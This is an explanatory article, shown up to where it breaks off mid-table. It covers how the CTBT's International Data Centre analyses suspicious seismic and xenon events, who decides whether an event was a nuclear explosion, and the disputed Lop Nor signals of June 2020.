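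A government that wants both an analysis and an inspection must decide whether to wait for the analysis before requesting the inspection. If it waits, the aftershocks may have stopped by the time inspectors arrive. If it doesn't, the analysis would have to be ready within four days to influence the Council's vote. An analysis that was already complete could help, because the Director-General may give the Council any relevant information the secretariat has before the vote.

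A fixed deadline for the full analysis could push analysts to answer before the state had finished sending its data. A deadline for a preliminary reply, with a fuller report to follow, would avoid most of this problem.

### Before the treaty is in force

The Protocol gives these rights only to States Parties, so what signatories receive today depends on decisions of the Preparatory Commission. The 1996 resolution allows the Commission to operate the IDC provisionally "as necessary", and the Commission set the rules for access to data and routine products during this period in CTBTO's *Annex 9, Decision on access to IMS data and IDC products* (1998).

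A signatory can ask for expert technical analysis, and the secretariat may well help, but the signatory cannot yet rely on a treaty right. CTBTO's statement that the IDC must respond to signatories too is hard to reconcile with the Protocol's wording. The annual report for 2025 is more cautious and seems more accurate. It calls the analysis "a service foreseen by the Protocol", for which the IDC is preparing software.

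The difference would matter if the secretariat refused a request or sent a bill that the government thought unfair. There is no Executive Council to hear a complaint, but the government could take the matter to the Preparatory Commission, which tries to decide by consensus and otherwise needs a two-thirds majority on matters of substance. The 1996 resolution applies the treaty's funding rules to the Commission with some adjustments, so a dispute over the bill would probably still depend on what "reasonable efforts" means.

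Entry into force could also leave some of today's members worse off. Nine signatories have not ratified the treaty, six of which are Annex 2 states. The treaty can take effect without the other three, but they would then have to ratify it to gain the Protocol's right to an analysis.

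## Why does the data centre not rule on whether an event was a nuclear explosion?

The treaty leaves that decision to the States Parties. Under paragraph 18 of Part I of the Protocol, in the treaty text published by CTBTO, the IDC issues its bulletins and other routine products "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event".

The drafters did not repeat this reservation for expert technical analysis, although that service comes closest to identifying what an event was. But the results count as the requesting state's product, and no other government has to accept them, so the effect is much the same. Special studies have neither safeguard, presumably because a better estimate of an event's depth doesn't commit anyone to a view of what caused it.

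The United States reads the reservation broadly. According to the US commentary that FAS hosts, the IDC's conclusions are not an authoritative statement about the source of an event, only states may judge compliance, and no decision at the IDC or elsewhere in the organisation limits their freedom to do so. This interpretation does not bind other states, but it fits the wording of paragraph 18 well.

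### Measurement, cause and breach

When a government asks whether its neighbour has tested a bomb, it is asking what the instruments recorded, what caused it, and whether a state broke the treaty. The IDC is responsible for the measurements. Its analysts can help a state identify the cause, but that state makes the final judgement, and only the member states can decide that there has been a breach. In the invented case, the instruments recorded a magnitude 3.5 tremor in the top six kilometres of the crust, the likely cause was a blast at a copper mine, and nothing pointed to a breach.

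Criminal trials divide the work in a similar way. A pathologist may testify that a knife probably caused the wound, and the jury then decides whether the defendant committed murder.

For nuclear tests, though, identifying the cause comes much closer to deciding whether a state broke the treaty. A stabbing may be self-defence, but Article I bans every nuclear explosion and obliges each state to prevent them anywhere under its control. A state therefore has very little left to argue once everyone accepts that a nuclear explosion took place on its territory.

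Chalmers and Wingo identify a few things that could still be in dispute. It might not be obvious who caused an explosion in international waters. The nuclear-armed signatories seem to agree that the treaty bans any nuclear yield, which the United States interprets as any self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. A laboratory experiment designed to stay below that threshold could cross it by accident. Declassified US intelligence documents describe such an accident at a Chinese institute in 1993. Other states might treat an accident more leniently than a deliberate test.

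Except in these unusual cases, an international body that ruled on the cause of an event would in effect also rule on whether there was a breach. This is probably why paragraph 18 reserves judgements about the "nature" of an event, and not only judgements about compliance.

The rules for event screening are similarly cautious. International staff may tell governments that an event was probably not nuclear, but the rules include no category for events that look nuclear. Staff therefore never identify an event as a probable nuclear explosion in their routine bulletins.

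### What the negotiators disagreed about

When diplomats negotiated the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva between 1994 and 1996, some states argued that an independent international technical body should evaluate the evidence behind any request for an on-site inspection before the Executive Council considered it. The evaluators might have come from the secretariat. Another proposal was for a scientific advisory group to examine the accused state's explanation. Chalmers and Wingo describe these proposals, drawing on *The Final Test* (2003), a history of the talks by Jaap Ramaker, who chaired them in their last year, and three co-authors.

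The treaty contains neither proposal. Either one would have produced something close to an international opinion on an event's cause, at least in disputes that reached an inspection request.

The argument was mainly about delay. Several of the same states wanted clarification to come before an inspection "as a rule". Others objected because inspectors look for traces that soon disappear. A technical evaluation would also have caused delay, and probably more of it, since studying weak signals can take longer than writing a diplomatic reply. According to an internal summary written shortly before the talks ended, most delegations would accept compulsory clarification if it did not unduly hold up the Council or the inspectors. A few insisted on it as a precondition for any decision. The final text says only that states "should, whenever possible" try to clarify the matter first.

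Israel, India and Pakistan were among the states that wanted compulsory clarification before the Council considered an inspection request. A state that expects accusations from its rivals has an interest in adding a step before an inspection can be approved. Independent evaluation, as these proposals framed it, would have done more to restrain inspections than to help governments without seismologists.

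States also disagreed about evidence from national technical means, which include a country's own satellites and seismometers. Some wanted the Council to disregard such evidence when it considered an inspection, and others wanted requests that relied on it to be treated separately. The treaty allows states to use it. The United States had a great deal of this evidence, so it stood to lose if an international finding could contradict its intelligence agencies. In its commentary, the United States insisted that the IDC cannot constrain a state's judgement, which is consistent with that interest.

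Paragraphs 18 to 20 read like a compromise. States with few instruments got event screening and free help in finding an event's cause, and states with many instruments kept the right to disagree with the result.

### The signals of 22 June 2020

In the dispute over Lop Nor, DiNanno (2026), the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a "yield producing nuclear test" on 22 June 2020 and had used decoupling to hide its tests. The speech, published in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, contained no seismic data. Yeaw gave the event's time and magnitude 11 days later, and on 23 February identified the source of the data as a monitoring station in Kazakhstan.

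Even the measurements are uncertain, and governments have heard different accounts of how many events there were. The CTBTO statement of 17 February describes two small events 12 seconds apart, with approximate coordinates about 59 kilometres from each other. US officials have described a single event. According to the Arms Control Association, NORSAR also described a single small signal and said it could not determine the location precisely.

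Yeaw called the event "a probable explosion", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. Yeaw based this on comparisons with past explosions and earthquakes, and added that the signals suggested one shot and were not typical of mining. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, told NPR (2026) that the ratios between different seismic waves fitted an explosion. But Dando thought a natural event was still possible because the signal was weak and came from a single station.

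The region also has more seismic activity than the official bulletin suggests. Kitov used software to search three days of network data from a wide area around Lop Nor and found 30 candidate events, 20 of them between 06:00 and 15:00. Kitov took this timing as a hint that most came from open-pit mines and other industry, so small man-made disturbances are probably common there. No analyst had reviewed the candidates, and the study does not discuss the signals at 09:18, so it neither supports nor undermines the US claim.

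Other kinds of evidence have not helped much. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found nothing conclusive for or against the allegation. The Polish foreign-policy institute PISM (2026) points out that a large conventional explosion could look like a nuclear test. So could a subcritical experiment, which involves no self-sustaining chain reaction and which the treaty permits.

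The estimated size of the explosion, if it was one and not an earthquake, depends heavily on assumptions about the site. According to AFP's *Russia says new US nuclear tests could spur dangerous 'domino effect'* (2026), Yeaw put the yield at 10 tonnes, assuming that hard rock below the water table surrounded the device. That is a fiftieth of the 500 tonnes that the network can reliably identify. But DiNanno had accused China of decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large cavity to weaken the seismic waves. The Arms Control Association cites a 2012 US National Academies report that puts the reduction at a factor of 20 to 40 in rock other than salt. With that reduction, the same signal could come from a nuclear explosion of 200 to 400 tonnes.

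The United States has since tried to improve its understanding of decoupled explosions. Singh reported that data from its September 2026 experiment in Nevada would help validate scientific models and refine detection algorithms. Better algorithms may get more information from the 2020 recordings, but they cannot provide data from places that had no station at the time.

The public evidence makes an explosion plausible but doesn't prove that it was nuclear. The US government may have stronger evidence. PISM notes that the relevant intelligence reports are still partly secret. It infers from the lack of objections in Congress that the agencies were confident in their sources, but other governments can't check that inference.

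Whether China broke an obligation is a separate question. The Arms Control Association describes the speech as the first direct US accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory. China denies any test. Because the treaty is not in force, there is no Executive Council to consider the accusation.

### When a technical statement becomes a verdict

The CTBTO never ruled on the US allegation, but its statements served as a ruling. In the first, on 6 February, Floyd reported that the network had detected nothing resembling a nuclear test at the time in question. Floyd also mentioned subsequent, more detailed analyses, but did not say who had requested them or whether they were special studies.

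Five days later, China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited this statement in an interview rejecting the accusation, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). In a second statement, on 17 February, Floyd disclosed the two small events but did not identify their cause.

The two statements are compatible, because the network can record unexplained signals without detecting anything that looks like a nuclear test. But a minister who read only the first statement could easily have concluded that the experts in Vienna had cleared China, when the second made clear that they had not. The first statement did mention the 500-tonne limit, in a separate paragraph, but it would have been much clearer if Floyd had disclosed the unexplained signals at the same time.

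The CTBTO's earlier publicity made the misunderstanding more likely. In October 2025, a CTBTO statement claimed that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet". Anyone who believed that would take the lack of a detection as proof that there had been no test. Floyd was more careful in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 23 February (*Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, 2026). He asked whether the organisation could confidently determine the origin of everything the system registers, and answered no, "at least not with today's technology".

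An expert technical analysis would make the distinction harder to maintain than these statements did. Suppose one of China's neighbours had requested an analysis, and IDC staff had written that the signals resembled past explosions more than past earthquakes. Legally, that conclusion would be the neighbour's. But newspapers would report, with some justification, that the CTBTO had found signs of an explosion, since CTBTO employees had chosen the method, done the work and written the conclusion.

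The distinction between analysing an event and ruling on it still holds in law, because no penalty or inspection follows automatically from such a report and every government may reject it. It also holds politically on whether a state broke the treaty, because a competent analyst can describe a likely explosion without mentioning anyone's treaty obligations. But on what caused the event, the distinction is mostly a formality in politics. The ownership rule makes it clear that the organisation has not endorsed the answer, but most governments will judge the report by who did the analysis.

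The analysts could word the report so that it is harder to quote as a verdict. For the June 2020 signals, they might say that an explosion was more likely than an earthquake, that the data could not distinguish a chemical explosion from a nuclear one, and that nearly all the evidence came from one station. This would also be more useful to a minister than just "inconclusive".

### From suspicion to a decision

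Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects a nuclear explosion will have several options. It can skip the early ones or use them at the same time.

| What the state can do | Time limit | How an expert analysis could help |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the other state for clarification | 48 hours for a reply | It shows which event and which data need explaining |
| Ask the Director-General for information | None | A finished report is among the information the secretariat holds |
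| Ask the Executive Council to obtain clarification | 96 hours in total | It gives the state something to check the reply against |
| Request an on-site inspection | 96 hours for the Council to decide | It supports the location and the grounds for suspicion |
| Seek measures under Article V | None | It is one piece of evidence alongside the inspectors' report |

The simplest course is to ask the neighbour directly. It might reply within the 48 hours that a construction company had set off five tonnes of explosives, and offer the company's records. Voluntary notifications would rarely make the question unnecessary, because under the Protocol they cover only chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more. Yeaw estimates that the June 2020 event was equivalent to five tonnes of conventional explosives, so an innocent blast of that size would have gone unreported.

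If a state asks for help, the Director-General must provide "appropriate information in the possession of the Technical Secretariat". This could include recordings, bulletins and any analysis the IDC has already finished. The provision does not entitle the state to the Director-General's opinion on whether anyone has broken the treaty.

If the state asks through the Executive Council, the Council has 24 hours to forward the question to the other state, which then has 48 hours to answer. The Council has another 24 hours to pass the answer back. If the first state finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more information. If it is still dissatisfied, it can request a special meeting, at which the Council may recommend measures.

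None of this has to happen before a state requests an inspection, but the request must either report the results of any clarification or explain why the state did not seek it. Under Article IV, the request must rest on IMS data, information from national technical means, or both. An expert technical analysis may draw on both, so it would be well suited to supporting a request.

The location would matter most, because an inspection area must be continuous and may not extend more than 50 kilometres in any direction. If the treaty had been in force in June 2020, no single inspection could have covered both points the CTBTO later published. The requesting state would have had to choose one, or show that better analysis placed the two closer together. It could have sought that result through a special study or an expert technical analysis.

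The state would then need 30 of the Council's 51 members to vote in favour, so abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Thirty governments seem unlikely to vote to send inspectors into China over a magnitude 2.75 signal that came mostly from one station. Chalmers and Wingo quote a warning from the US National Academy of Sciences that the Council may demand so much evidence that it never approves an inspection.

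An expert analysis could persuade some undecided members, especially those with no analysts, but it could also make approval of an inspection less likely. If the analysis left the cause uncertain, a government that wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing could cite that uncertainty as a reason to abstain. Yet uncertainty is a reason to inspect, since an inspection is meant to find out what remote data cannot show. The National Academy judged that inspectors would very probably find evidence of an explosion larger than about 100 tonnes. Inspectors might miss a 10-tonne test but would probably detect a decoupled one of 200 to 400 tonnes.

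An inspection team may have up to 40 people in the country at a time, except during drilling, and may stay for 60 days, which can be extended by 70. The secretariat is practising for such inspections. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a field exercise in Namibia, according to an interview with Floyd in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

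The inspectors do not rule on compliance either. They report their findings, and the Council then considers whether a violation has occurred. Under Article V, the conference of States Parties can suspend a violator's rights, recommend collective measures consistent with international law, or refer the case to the United Nations. If the case is urgent, the Council can itself refer it to the United Nations. According to Chalmers and Wingo, decisions to redress a violation need at least two-thirds support.

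### Would an international verdict be better?

The best argument for having the data centre give a verdict is that many governments cannot judge events for themselves. Paragraph 18 gives every state the final say on the nature of an event, but a country with one seismologist may only be able to choose which ally to believe, such as the United States or China.

Other arms control bodies give their staff a larger role. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency must report non-compliance to its director general, who passes the report to the board of governors. The secretariat of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) must tell its executive council about doubts over compliance. Member states still decide what to do, but they start from an official finding.

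Such findings can have consequences. The OPCW found good reason to think that Syria had carried out chemical attacks in 2017. Its executive council then required Syria to declare its weapons and facilities properly. In 2021, after the OPCW reported no new declarations, the member states suspended some of Syria's rights. Suspending them would have been much harder without the official findings.

Russia's conduct after two poisonings suggests that a finding helps less when the accused state is powerful. In 2018 the United Kingdom identified the nerve agent used against Sergei and Yulia Skripal as Novichok, and the OPCW independently confirmed this at its request. The process was quite similar to an expert technical analysis, since a state asked international specialists about a specific event and drew its own conclusion about who was responsible. Russia rejected the accusation, and the OPCW's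 member states never resolved the matter. After the OPCW found that Novichok had also poisoned Alexei Navalny, Russia questioned even the identification. Bulgaria, speaking for the 45 states that sought an explanation, acknowledged that the OPCW could not confirm whether the Russian state had carried out the attack.

Identifying a nuclear explosion from seismic data is also harder than analysing a blood sample. Chalmers and Wingo cite the British government's view that no remote method can establish beyond doubt that an underground event was man-made and nuclear. North Korea announced its six tests, so those needed no ruling. Rulings from the data centre would be most useful for small, ambiguous events, but it would have to call many of these "undetermined". The accused government would then say that this cleared it, much as Li used the first CTBTO statement.

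If the IDC's analysts could find a state guilty of a nuclear test, governments would have much more reason to care who was hired and to press the analysts for the answer they wanted. The IDC also depends on data from stations in the countries it might have to judge.

These objections justify leaving states to decide whether the treaty was breached, but they are a weaker reason for the IDC to say nothing about an event's cause. In February 2026, the most useful public statements for a government outside the dispute were probably NORSAR's and Floyd's second one, because both explained what the data could not settle. The IDC could offer the same kind of help on request, with probabilities where the evidence allows them, and paragraph 18 would not prevent it.

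More data would help more than giving the data centre a new power to rule on events. Floyd told the Conference on Disarmament that states could take voluntary steps before the treaty is in force, and that the technology to improve the network exists, "albeit at a cost". Yeaw said China had refused to allow seismic stations as close to Lop Nor as those the United States permits near its own test site in Nevada. A few good recordings from that distance might have shown whether there were one or two events in June 2020, and whether either was an explosion.

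## How do analysts examine a single event more closely?

For a single event, analysts can use methods that would be too slow or too specific to one area for the routine bulletin. Most of these methods compare a new signal with older ones from the same area, or one radioactive isotope with another. Kitov, Rozhkov and colleagues present prototypes for seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound (SHI) signals in *New applications at the IDC for SHI Expert Technical Analysis*. Radioactive gas requires different methods, and it is hard to tell whether a gas sample and a tremor have the same source.

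### Matching a signal to earlier ones

Two explosions at the same spot produce recordings of nearly the same shape at any given station, because the waves cross the same rock on the way. Cross-correlation turns this resemblance into a number. An analyst takes the recording of an earlier event, called the master event, lines it up with the new recording and calculates

C = Σxᵢyᵢ / √(Σxᵢ² × Σyᵢ²)

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the heights of the two traces at each successive moment. Traces of the same shape give a C of 1, and unrelated traces give a value near 0. The size of the signal makes no difference: if the new trace is an exact copy at a hundredth of the height, C is still 1. In practice, background noise lowers it.

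Software compares the master, a recorded signal from a known event, with a continuous recording one step at a time, recalculating the correlation coefficient C at each step. A sudden peak in C marks a signal that resembles the master. This method can find signals too weak for the routine detector, which responds only to a rise in signal strength.

IDC staff have built this method into a prototype called the Spot Check Tool. It is meant for the reviewer who checks whether the bulletin is complete and consistent. The main steps are as follows:

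1. The reviewer chooses master events near the place of interest.
2. The software searches each station's recordings for signals like those of the masters.
3. It works out when each signal would have left the source, using the master's travel time to that station. If several stations give about the same starting time, it forms a candidate event close to the master.
4. If two candidates rely on the same signal, it decides which should keep it.
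5. It compares the remaining candidates with the IDC's existing lists.

An automatic mode is designed to run every day. It compares its event list with the routine automatic lists that same day, and with the Reviewed Event Bulletin once analysts have finished it. The interactive mode would suit a state asking about a signal missing from the bulletin, because the reviewer can choose the master events and the period to search.

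The method works well at North Korea's test site. Kitov and colleagues used 29 master events there (six nuclear tests and 23 aftershocks) and two stations, KSRS in South Korea and USRK in the Russian Far East. The weakest aftershock in their results had a relative magnitude of about 2.5 but still matched 12 of the masters at KSRS and 23 at USRK. The aftershocks fell into two clusters, one for the fifth test and one for the sixth, so the method can separate sources that are close together.

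A match is better evidence of an event's location than of its type. The nuclear test of September 2016 matched 25 master events at station KSRS and 27 at USRK. Only six of the master events were explosions, so most of the matches were with aftershocks.

For the invented tremor of 2 March, the obvious master events are the 12 mine blasts that the small country's seismometers had recorded. Suppose the tremor scored 0.7 against the best match among them and no more than 0.3 against any earthquake in the region. Analysts could then reasonably think that it came from the mine or very near it. The match would not be fully reassuring, because someone who wanted to hide a nuclear test might choose a working mine so that the signal would resemble those of its blasts.

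Many places have no suitable master event. Kitov and colleagues are therefore experimenting with synthetic masters, which analysts calculate from a model of the source and the rock. They also list a technique for separating the overlapping signals of different events, which could help if a small explosion happened during an earthquake. Other methods use the constant faint shaking of the ground to map the rock beneath a station. Better maps would make event locations more accurate, but this work was still preliminary and used data from three stations in the United States.

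### Depth and movement at the source

Analysts can estimate an event's moment tensor without an earlier event for comparison. A moment tensor is a symmetric 3 × 3 table of numbers, six of them independent, that describes the forces at the source. The three numbers on the diagonal give the push or pull in the north–south, east–west and vertical directions. An ideal explosion pushes equally in all three directions, so its diagonal is (1, 1, 1). A vertical fault that slips sideways can have a diagonal of (1, −1, 0), in which the push and pull cancel.

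The average of the diagonal therefore measures the change in volume. It is 1 for the ideal explosion and 0 for the fault. Real events usually fall in between, partly because explosions crack rock and set off slip on nearby faults.

To estimate the tensor, the software assumes a depth and calculates the recordings that each of the six numbers would produce at every station. It then finds the combination that best fits the real recordings. It repeats this for other depths and keeps the depth with the smallest misfit. The IDC's prototype for this work is a program called ParMT.

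The depth estimate relies partly on echoes. Some waves go directly down from the source towards a distant station, while others go up first and reflect off the surface. If the source is 3.5 kilometres deep and the waves travel at 6 kilometres a second, the echo arrives up to 1.2 seconds after the direct wave. For a source at 500 metres, the gap is less than 0.2 seconds, so the two are hard to tell apart.

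Depth can be more useful than the tensor itself, since a source many kilometres down cannot be a bomb. But the method is least certain near the surface, where all nuclear tests take place. Some kinds of slip produce very weak waves there, and a shallow explosion and certain vertical movements of rock can produce similar signals at distant stations.

The CTBTO's 2024 anniversary volume reports that a shallow earthquake in Canada looked like an explosion, while Chagai-I, Pakistan's nuclear test of 28 May 1998, looked more like an earthquake. Kitov and colleagues give the Canadian earthquake's depth as 3.5 kilometres, which would be very deep for a nuclear test. An analyst who trusted that depth could have avoided mistaking the earthquake for an explosion.

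Chagai-I is the more worrying case because the method nearly missed a real test, possibly because the explosion released stress already stored in the rock, which adds earthquake-like waves to those of the blast. The monitoring network had also hardly been built in 1998, so there were fewer recordings. More stations might have improved the result, but a country asking about a magnitude 3.6 tremor may not have many good recordings either.

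### Comparing P waves with S waves

An explosion compresses the rock around it, producing strong compressional waves, or P waves. An earthquake produces relatively stronger shear waves, or S waves, because one side of a fault slides past the other. Seismologists used the ratio of P-wave to S-wave strength to help explain the 1997 Novaya Zemlya event.

The comparison is usually clearest at high frequencies. An analyst measures the amplitude of each wave within a narrow band, such as 6 to 8 cycles a second, and divides one by the other. A single ratio can mislead, however, because the rock along one path may weaken S waves more than usual. It is better to combine several stations with the squared Mahalanobis distance:

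D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the list of ratios for the new event, one per station and usually in logarithms, and m is the average of such lists for known explosions. S is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the explosions' ratios vary at each station and how closely the ratios at different stations vary together.

With one station, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the average. With two, it also depends on how the stations' readings are correlated. Suppose the correlation for explosions is 0.8, so those that score high at station A usually score high at station B. An event one standard deviation above average at both stations has a D² of only 1.1. If it is one standard deviation above at A and one below at B, D² is 10. Each reading is still only one standard deviation from average, but the combination is unusual for an explosion.

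*Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks* (2017) tests this method on North Korea's six nuclear explosions and six aftershocks of the last two explosions. The test used KSRS, USRK and a third station, MDJ in north-east China. At frequencies above 4 cycles a second, D² between the explosions and the aftershocks was more than 100. At USRK alone, between 6 and 12 cycles a second, the aftershocks' D² from the average explosion was more than 21,000.

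Kitov and colleagues give similar results, with D² values of 0.1 to 4.2 within each group and 100 to 20,000 between the groups. They compare these with a critical value of 16.3. If the ratios follow a normal distribution and analysts know the true average and covariance, only one explosion in 1,000 would have a D² above 16.3 at three stations.

Six explosions are too few to estimate the average and covariance precisely, so the threshold of 16.3 is too low. The standard correction for small samples raises it to about 70 if analysts estimate the covariance from both groups, and to about 820 if they use only the explosions. The largest separations easily exceed both thresholds, but a value just above 100 exceeds only the lower one. The two groups still look clearly different, but the odds of confusing them are less certain than they would be if 16.3 were the right threshold.

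A bigger limitation is that all 12 events came from one well-studied site. The 2017 paper says its results cannot be directly extended even to ordinary earthquakes in the same area, because it compared the explosions only with their aftershocks. An analyst studying Lop Nor or the invented copper mine would need reference events from that site.

MDJ is not part of the IMS, so a state that asked for a similar comparison would have to supply that station's recordings itself.

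Suppose the tremor of 2 March, as recorded at the two national stations, has a D² of 3 from the mine blasts and 60 from the region's earthquakes. That would be good evidence of an explosion, but it wouldn't show what kind. Mines usually fire many charges in quick succession, which can leave a recognisable pattern, but a single chemical charge and a nuclear device push on the rock in much the same way. Radioactive gas may help to tell them apart.

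### What xenon isotopes can tell

*Statistical Hypotheses and Associated Thresholds for CTBT-Relevant Nuclear Event Screening* (Liu, Kunkle and colleagues, 2024) describes three tests for a xenon sample. The first checks whether the detector counted more decays than its own background would explain. The second checks whether the concentration is unusual for that station, compared with its samples from a period such as the previous 365 days. The IDC assigns level A to samples without xenon, level B to normal amounts and level C to abnormal ones. The third test checks whether the mixture of isotopes fits a nuclear explosion better than a civil nuclear facility.

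The invented sample would easily pass the first two tests, since it was well above the station's highest reading of the previous year. The third test is harder because the mixture changes over time.

Each isotope decays at its own rate. After a time t, the activity that remains is A(t) = A₀ × 2^(−t/T), where A₀ is the activity at the start and T is the half-life. Suppose a cloud of gas starts with 800 units of xenon-135 activity and 100 of xenon-133, and no new xenon forms. Three days, or 72 hours, is almost eight half-lives for xenon-135 but little more than half of one for xenon-133:

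| | Half-life | Activity at the start | Activity after three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-135 | 9.14 hours | 800 | 3.4 |
| Xenon-133 | 5.25 days | 100 | 67.3 |
| Ratio of the two | | 8 | 0.05 |

Wind spreads both isotopes equally, so dilution doesn't affect their ratio. An analyst can therefore use the ratio to estimate how long the gas has been decaying. If it started at 8 and is now 0.05, about three days have passed.

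The estimated age is fairly insensitive to errors in the starting ratio. If the true ratio was 4 or 16, the estimate changes by only about ten hours. An error of a factor of ten shifts it by about 33 hours, which may be enough for analysts to link the gas to the wrong tremor.

The IDC's routine reports flag a sample as possibly coming from an explosion if its ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is above 5. In their three-day calculation, Liu and colleagues find that gas from a uranium explosion has a ratio of 7.94 after one day and 1.29 after two. Gas may take from one to a few days to reach a station, so the ratio has often fallen below 5 before anyone can sample it. Liu and colleagues conclude that this threshold does not work and suggest 1 instead.

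They say the same of the threshold for xenon-133m, an excited form of xenon-133. The present rule requires a ratio of xenon-133m to xenon-133 above 0.3, but their calculated ratio after one day is 0.0645. They suggest lowering the threshold to 0.01.

### Complications for the isotope clock

Much of the xenon from an explosion forms over the following hours and days as radioactive iodine decays, a process called ingrowth. Iodine-135 turns into xenon-135 with a half-life of about 6.6 hours, and iodine-133 turns into xenon-133 with a half-life of about 21 hours. The table leaves out this ingrowth and treats the two isotopes as decaying independently.

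Ingrowth adds to both isotopes, so it can raise or lower their ratio. If both isotopes only decayed, the ratio would fall from 1.29 on the second day to about 0.008 on the fifth. Liu and colleagues include ingrowth and give 0.0094 for the fifth day. The decay-only calculation is therefore reasonably accurate over those three days, but it would be inaccurate for the first few hours, when much of the xenon has yet to form.

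After an underground explosion, xenon gas can rise through cracks, while much of the iodine may stay behind in the cavity or the cooling rock, where it can no longer add xenon to the escaped gas. If the gas leaks out slowly, the sample may also contain xenon that separated at different times. The analyst cannot observe when the xenon separated or how it escaped and has to assume a release scenario, so one measured ratio may fit several ages.

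Sampling also lowers the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133. A station may collect air for 12 hours, and xenon-135 keeps decaying in the sampler as it does. If the concentration in the air is constant, as analysts routinely assume, the ratio in the finished sample is about a third lower than in the air. Analysts can correct for this.

A high ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 is good evidence that the gas was produced recently, but not that it came from an explosion, because medical isotope plants can release xenon that resembles xenon from a bomb.

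At USX75, a US station in Virginia, Liu and colleagues found that more than 5 per cent of the xenon-135 to xenon-133 ratios measured in the routine background over about ten years were above the current threshold of 5. Lowering the threshold to 1 would catch more real explosions, but it could only add to these false alarms.

Analysts can add a second ratio by plotting the ratio of xenon-135 to xenon-133 against the ratio of xenon-133m to the longer-lived xenon-131m. Explosions and civil reactors tend to fall on different sides of a line on this plot, and all the ratios from the Virginia station fell on the civil side. But the plot needs all four isotopes, and xenon-135 soon disappears.

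Analysts can still learn from old gas, as North Korea's 2013 test shows. A station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m about eight weeks after the test. According to Liu and colleagues, the ratio of these two isotopes was within the station's normal range, so it would not have attracted attention by itself. The concentrations stood out because, taken together, they lay outside the usual background. Analysts therefore need to look at the amounts as well as the ratios.

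### Where the gas could have come from

Atmospheric transport modelling uses weather data to work out where sampled air had been. The IDC uses FLEXPART, a program that follows large numbers of simulated particles through the winds. It can track them forwards in time from a suspected source or backwards from a station.

A backward run divides the map into cells and the preceding days into time steps. For each cell and time step, it calculates how diluted a release there would have been when it reached the station. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, C = S × M, where C is the concentration at the station, S is the amount released and M is the dilution factor. Dividing the measured concentration by M gives the size of release at each place that would explain the measurement. The model covers only dilution, and analysts correct for radioactive decay afterwards.

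In the invented case, the corrected xenon-133 concentration was 2.2 millibecquerels per cubic metre. Suppose the model gives these dilution factors:

| Possible source | Dilution factor (per cubic metre) | Time in the air | Release needed (becquerels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotope plant | 10⁻¹⁵ | 3 days | 3.3 trillion |
| Copper mine | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6 days | 24 trillion |
| Distant research reactor | 10⁻²⁰ | 3 days | 330,000 trillion |

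The analysts could dismiss the research reactor because no ordinary release would be nearly that large. The isotope plant is a likely source if its records show a release of about 3 trillion becquerels on 5 March.

The mine is harder to exclude. A magnitude of 3.5 in hard rock might correspond very roughly to a nuclear explosion of 100 tonnes, which would produce about 1,000 trillion becquerels of xenon-133. A leak of 2 or 3 per cent of that gas soon after the explosion would be enough to explain the sample. The wind data alone would be consistent with either source, and the analysts would prefer the plant mainly because its own records account for the gas.

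More samples can narrow the search. If a second station was downwind of the mine on 7 March and detected nothing, a large leak from the mine becomes less likely. Later samples from the first station may also point to a different group of cells, and a single source has to be consistent with all the samples. But an error of a few hours in the assumed release time, or a small error in the wind data, can move the modelled plume a long way from the station.

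### Matching the gas to a tremor

The IDC has preliminary software for linking gas samples with seismic events. It uses a backward run to work out the sample's "field of regard", the area from which the air could have carried radioactive material to the station. It treats any event inside this area during the previous 14 days, or 60 days if the user chooses, as a possible match.

In *Analysis of Data Fusion between Waveform Events and Radionuclide Detections*, Fernández-Godino, Lucas and Myers (2022) of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California examined the software's results for 2021. They found that 20,924 of 38,037 events (55 per cent) had at least one possible link to a radionuclide detection, and that 41 per cent of the 37,728 detections had possible links to events. Nearly all of these links were presumably coincidences, since there was no known nuclear test that year.

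Events linked to any radionuclide detections had a median of 19, so a government that looked up a suspicious tremor might find a long list of samples that seemed to support its suspicion.

A link of this kind is therefore very weak evidence of a nuclear test, because more than half of ordinary events produce one too. Even if every nuclear test produced a link, finding one would raise the odds that an event was a test by a factor of only 1.8, going by the worldwide average. Odds of 1 to 1,000 would still be worse than 1 to 500 afterward.

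Coincidences are more common in some regions than in others. The station with the most links in 2021 was Takasaki, which picked up gas from North Korea's 2013 test. Japan has many earthquakes, and the station is downwind of many possible civil sources. Fernández-Godino and colleagues warn that a real test would be hard to separate from the background in such places unless the seismic signals or the gas were unmistakable.

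They recommend more screening of events and samples before or during the matching. Deep earthquakes could be dropped, for example, along with samples whose isotopes fit a known reactor. For a single event, an analyst can go further and check whether the details agree:

- Does the isotope clock give an age that fits the time of the tremor?
- Could an explosion of the estimated size have released enough gas?
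- Do the samples from other stations fit the same source?
- Can a known civil release explain the gas at least as well?

A match that passes these checks is much stronger evidence than one based only on place and time. In the invented case, the tremor and the gas would pass the second check, but the plant's records would explain the gas just as well. If the sample contained only xenon-133, the analysts could not apply the first check because there would be no ratio.

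### What each method can leave undecided

The government's seismologist will probably have to explain to ministers why so much work has not produced a certain answer. For the tremor of 2 March, the remaining doubts might be these:

| Method | Most useful result | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | The tremor came from near the mine | Whether the source was a routine blast |
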